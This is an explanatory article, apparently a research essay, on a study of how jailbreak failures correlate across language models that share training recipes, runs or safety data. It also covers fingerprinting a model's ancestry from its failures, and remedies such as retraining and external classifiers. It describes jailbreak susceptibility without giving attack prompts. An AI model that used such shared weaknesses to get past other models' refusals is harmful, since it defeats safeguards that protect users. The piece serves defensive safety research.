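The recipe mattered more for how often models complied overall, explaining 49 per cent of the variation between models. The training run explained 32 per cent and the order of the post-training examples 19 per cent. A recipe could therefore make every model trained on it easier to break without determining which jailbreaks work. Joint failures would then increase even if the models failed independently. For example, if two such models each complied with 40 per cent of requests instead of 30, they would both comply with the same request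 16 per cent of the time instead of 9.

The 49 per cent is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 70. When Chang and colleagues used a second judge model to label the answers, without correcting for its errors, the recipe explained only 23 per cent and the training run 49 per cent. The main judge often mislabelled refusals as compliance. Its labels gave an average compliance rate of 53 per cent, but checks against human labels reduced the estimate to 28 per cent. Human labels for four of the models also supported the finding about training runs, showing closer agreement within runs than between them.

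### What the models with different recipes had in common

Many of the recipes overlap, so the correlation of 0.779 doesn't show how alike two models would be if they shared no source. Sixteen of the 25 recipes are versions or mixtures of two text collections, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma. Most of the recipes also rely heavily on Common Crawl, so different recipes may contain many of the same pages.

Results from one unusual recipe suggest that a bigger change in the data would matter more. The recipe kept only the top 3 per cent of DCLM-Baseline's documents, as ranked by the FineWeb-Edu quality filter. Models trained on it had an average correlation of 0.794 with each other across runs, but only 0.647 with models from other recipes. Sharing this recipe added 0.146 to the correlation, close to the 0.179 added by sharing a training run. For the average recipe, sharing the recipe added 0.032 and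 sharing a run added 0.173.

The models also had the same Llama-style transformer architecture and post-training data. To test the effect of the safety data, Chang and colleagues replaced 110,800 of the 866,138 written examples used in supervised fine-tuning. The new examples came from other public safety datasets and contained the same number of refusals of harmful requests. The researchers kept the preference training and all other settings the same, and repeated the comparison for the DCLM-Baseline recipe.

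| Correlation of failure profiles | Same safety examples | Different safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same training run | 0.985 | 0.558 |
| Different runs on the same recipe | 0.814 | 0.470 |

Changing the safety examples lowered the correlation much more than changing the training run did. Chang and colleagues had predicted that two models from the same run would correlate above 0.811 even with different safety examples. The prediction failed, and they limited their conclusion about training runs to models with the same post-training.

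This experiment is some of the best evidence that models can inherit common weaknesses, because the researchers changed a source and kept almost everything else the same. Rival companies that download the same public safety data may end up with similar gaps in their models' refusals. But nearly all of the drop in correlation came from prompts in one test collection, WildJailbreak, and the original safety examples included training prompts from that collection. On the other jailbreaks, two models from the same run still correlated at 0.821 despite having different safety examples. Shared safety data may therefore matter mainly for attacks that resemble its examples.

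The Allen Institute's own OLMo 2 1B, which was not part of the experiment, also gives some idea of how far the 0.779 depends on what the models shared. It had similar post-training but a different pretraining run and data mix. After its preference training, its failure profile had an average correlation of 0.636 with those of the 150 models.

It isn't clear whether training runs would matter as much in frontier models. On that recipe, sharing a run added 0.204 to the correlation for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 for those with 300 million, and 0.171 for those with one billion, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. If larger models' failures depend less on the particular run, this would fit the finding by Goel and colleagues that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

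Older research on BERT models, cited by Chang and colleagues, suggests the opposite. In that work, a new pretraining seed changed ordinary task predictions less than a new fine-tuning seed did. How much the pretraining run matters may therefore depend on the kind of failure as well as the size of the model. Repeating the experiment with larger models would be expensive but possible, since another group trained ten 7-billion-weight models that differed only in their starting weights, using about 15,000 processor-hours for each.

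### Failures as fingerprints of ancestry

Models from the same training run fail so similarly that their failures can show which run they came from. Chang and colleagues took one of the two models from each of 75 runs as a reference, then matched each remaining model to the reference with the closest failure profile. All 75 matches were correct. When they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts, an average of 98 per cent of the matches were correct, compared with about 1 per cent from guessing.

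The profiles identified data recipes less reliably. When the reference models came from two of a recipe's runs and the models to identify came from the third, the method found the right recipe in 24 of 50 cases. That is 48 per cent, far better than the 4 per cent expected from guessing, so the recipe did affect the profiles.

Such a test could help detect undisclosed ancestry, for example if a company claimed to have trained a model from scratch but had adapted someone else's open model. It would require only 1,000 answers, 20 to each of 50 prompts. The test might also help explain why text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3 gave almost identical wrong answers.

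The 98 per cent figure applies only when both models have had the same post-training, which a company adapting someone else's model would be unlikely to copy exactly. After Chang and colleagues changed the safety examples, they identified the right run only 14 per cent of the time with 50 prompts and 87 per cent with 1,000. With all 3,211 usable prompts, they identified all 12 models they tried, but some only barely. In the closest case, the right run's correlation was just 0.001 higher than that of the closest wrong run.

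Shared safety data could also be mistaken for shared ancestry. Two models from the same run had a correlation of 0.558 when their safety examples differed, while models from different recipes averaged 0.779 when their safety examples matched. An investigator who took every high correlation to mean copied weights could accuse the wrong developer. The method also always picks the closest reference, even if the true ancestor isn't one of the references.

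A more reliable test would fine-tune each suspected ancestor on several safety datasets before comparing it with the disputed model. Comparing models that have no known connection but were trained on the same safety data would show how high the correlation can get without shared weights. Testers would also need access to the disputed model without any separate filter that blocks harmful requests, since the filter would change the profile.

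Even a reliable match would be evidence only that two models share weights, not that their companies used the same web pages or distilled the same teacher. Rival frontier companies generally train their own base models, so the test is better suited to checking claims about adapted models than to explaining why GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 might fail in similar ways.

### Observations that distinguish inheritance from convergence

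No single correlation can separate the two explanations, but they make different predictions about what happens when the sources change.

| Observation | Expected if models inherited the weakness | Expected if they converged on it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers remove the suspected source and retrain | The weakness becomes rarer | It remains about as common |
| A developer trains without the source from the start | Its models mostly lack the weakness | Its models acquire it anyway |
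| Several models make a particular error | It is one of many equally likely mistakes | It follows from a rule that usually works |
| Models become more capable while their shared sources stay the same | There is no particular reason for the weakness to spread | It may spread as more models learn the same pattern |

The first test needs several training runs for each version of the data. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, comparing one model from each of two recipes misidentified the recipe that produced more compliant models 23 per cent of the time. The standard error of a recipe's average compliance was 3.4 percentage points with one run and 2.0 points with three. A company that removed a dataset, retrained once and found fewer failures could easily mistake chance for an effect of the data.

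Researchers also need to check that removing the source removes the information. If they delete one website's false date but leave 50 copies elsewhere, the error may persist even though the models inherited it from shared data. Comparing models trained on collections with very little overlap would be a better test, provided the models were similar in size and general ability.

When retraining isn't possible, the content of an error can help show whether it came from a shared source. But even odd errors can arise twice independently, as the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" apparently did, so researchers should look for several unusual errors that occur together.

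Many common weaknesses probably have more than one cause. A model might learn from ordinary fiction that characters stay in role, which makes it more likely to comply with role-play jailbreaks. If its developer then trained it on a public safety dataset with few role-play examples, the weakness would remain. Replacing the dataset might help a lot, but that wouldn't show that the dataset created the tendency.

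### Why the remedies differ

If models inherit a weakness from a dataset, the publisher can correct the data and developers can retrain on the new version. A company can also protect itself by buying different data or using a different teacher model, as long as the replacement doesn't come from the same source.

Fixing convergent weaknesses requires changing what training rewards, since other ordinary data will probably teach the same pattern. A developer could add maths problems that contain irrelevant numbers, or practice tasks in which the agent earns a high score only if it stops when it finds a real system. Discouraging fragile patterns may reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, because those patterns are useful most of the time. Companies competing on ordinary benchmarks therefore have a reason to leave the patterns in place.

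A check outside the model can help with either kind of weakness if it works differently from the model. The way school problems are usually written doesn't affect a calculator's answer, and a rule that blocks an agent's internet access works whether or not the agent recognises a real website. Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers that screen for harmful content, partly because developers can update them without retraining the main model. But a classifier built from another language model could share the weakness it is supposed to catch.

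Using a second company's model helps most with weaknesses that come from chance in training. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, 41 per cent of the jailbreaks that were reliable on one model weren't reliable on a model trained with a different recipe. Because training runs differ, developers should also repeat their tests on each new run. A jailbreak that failed against the old model may work on its replacement, even if the company trained both on the same data in the same way.
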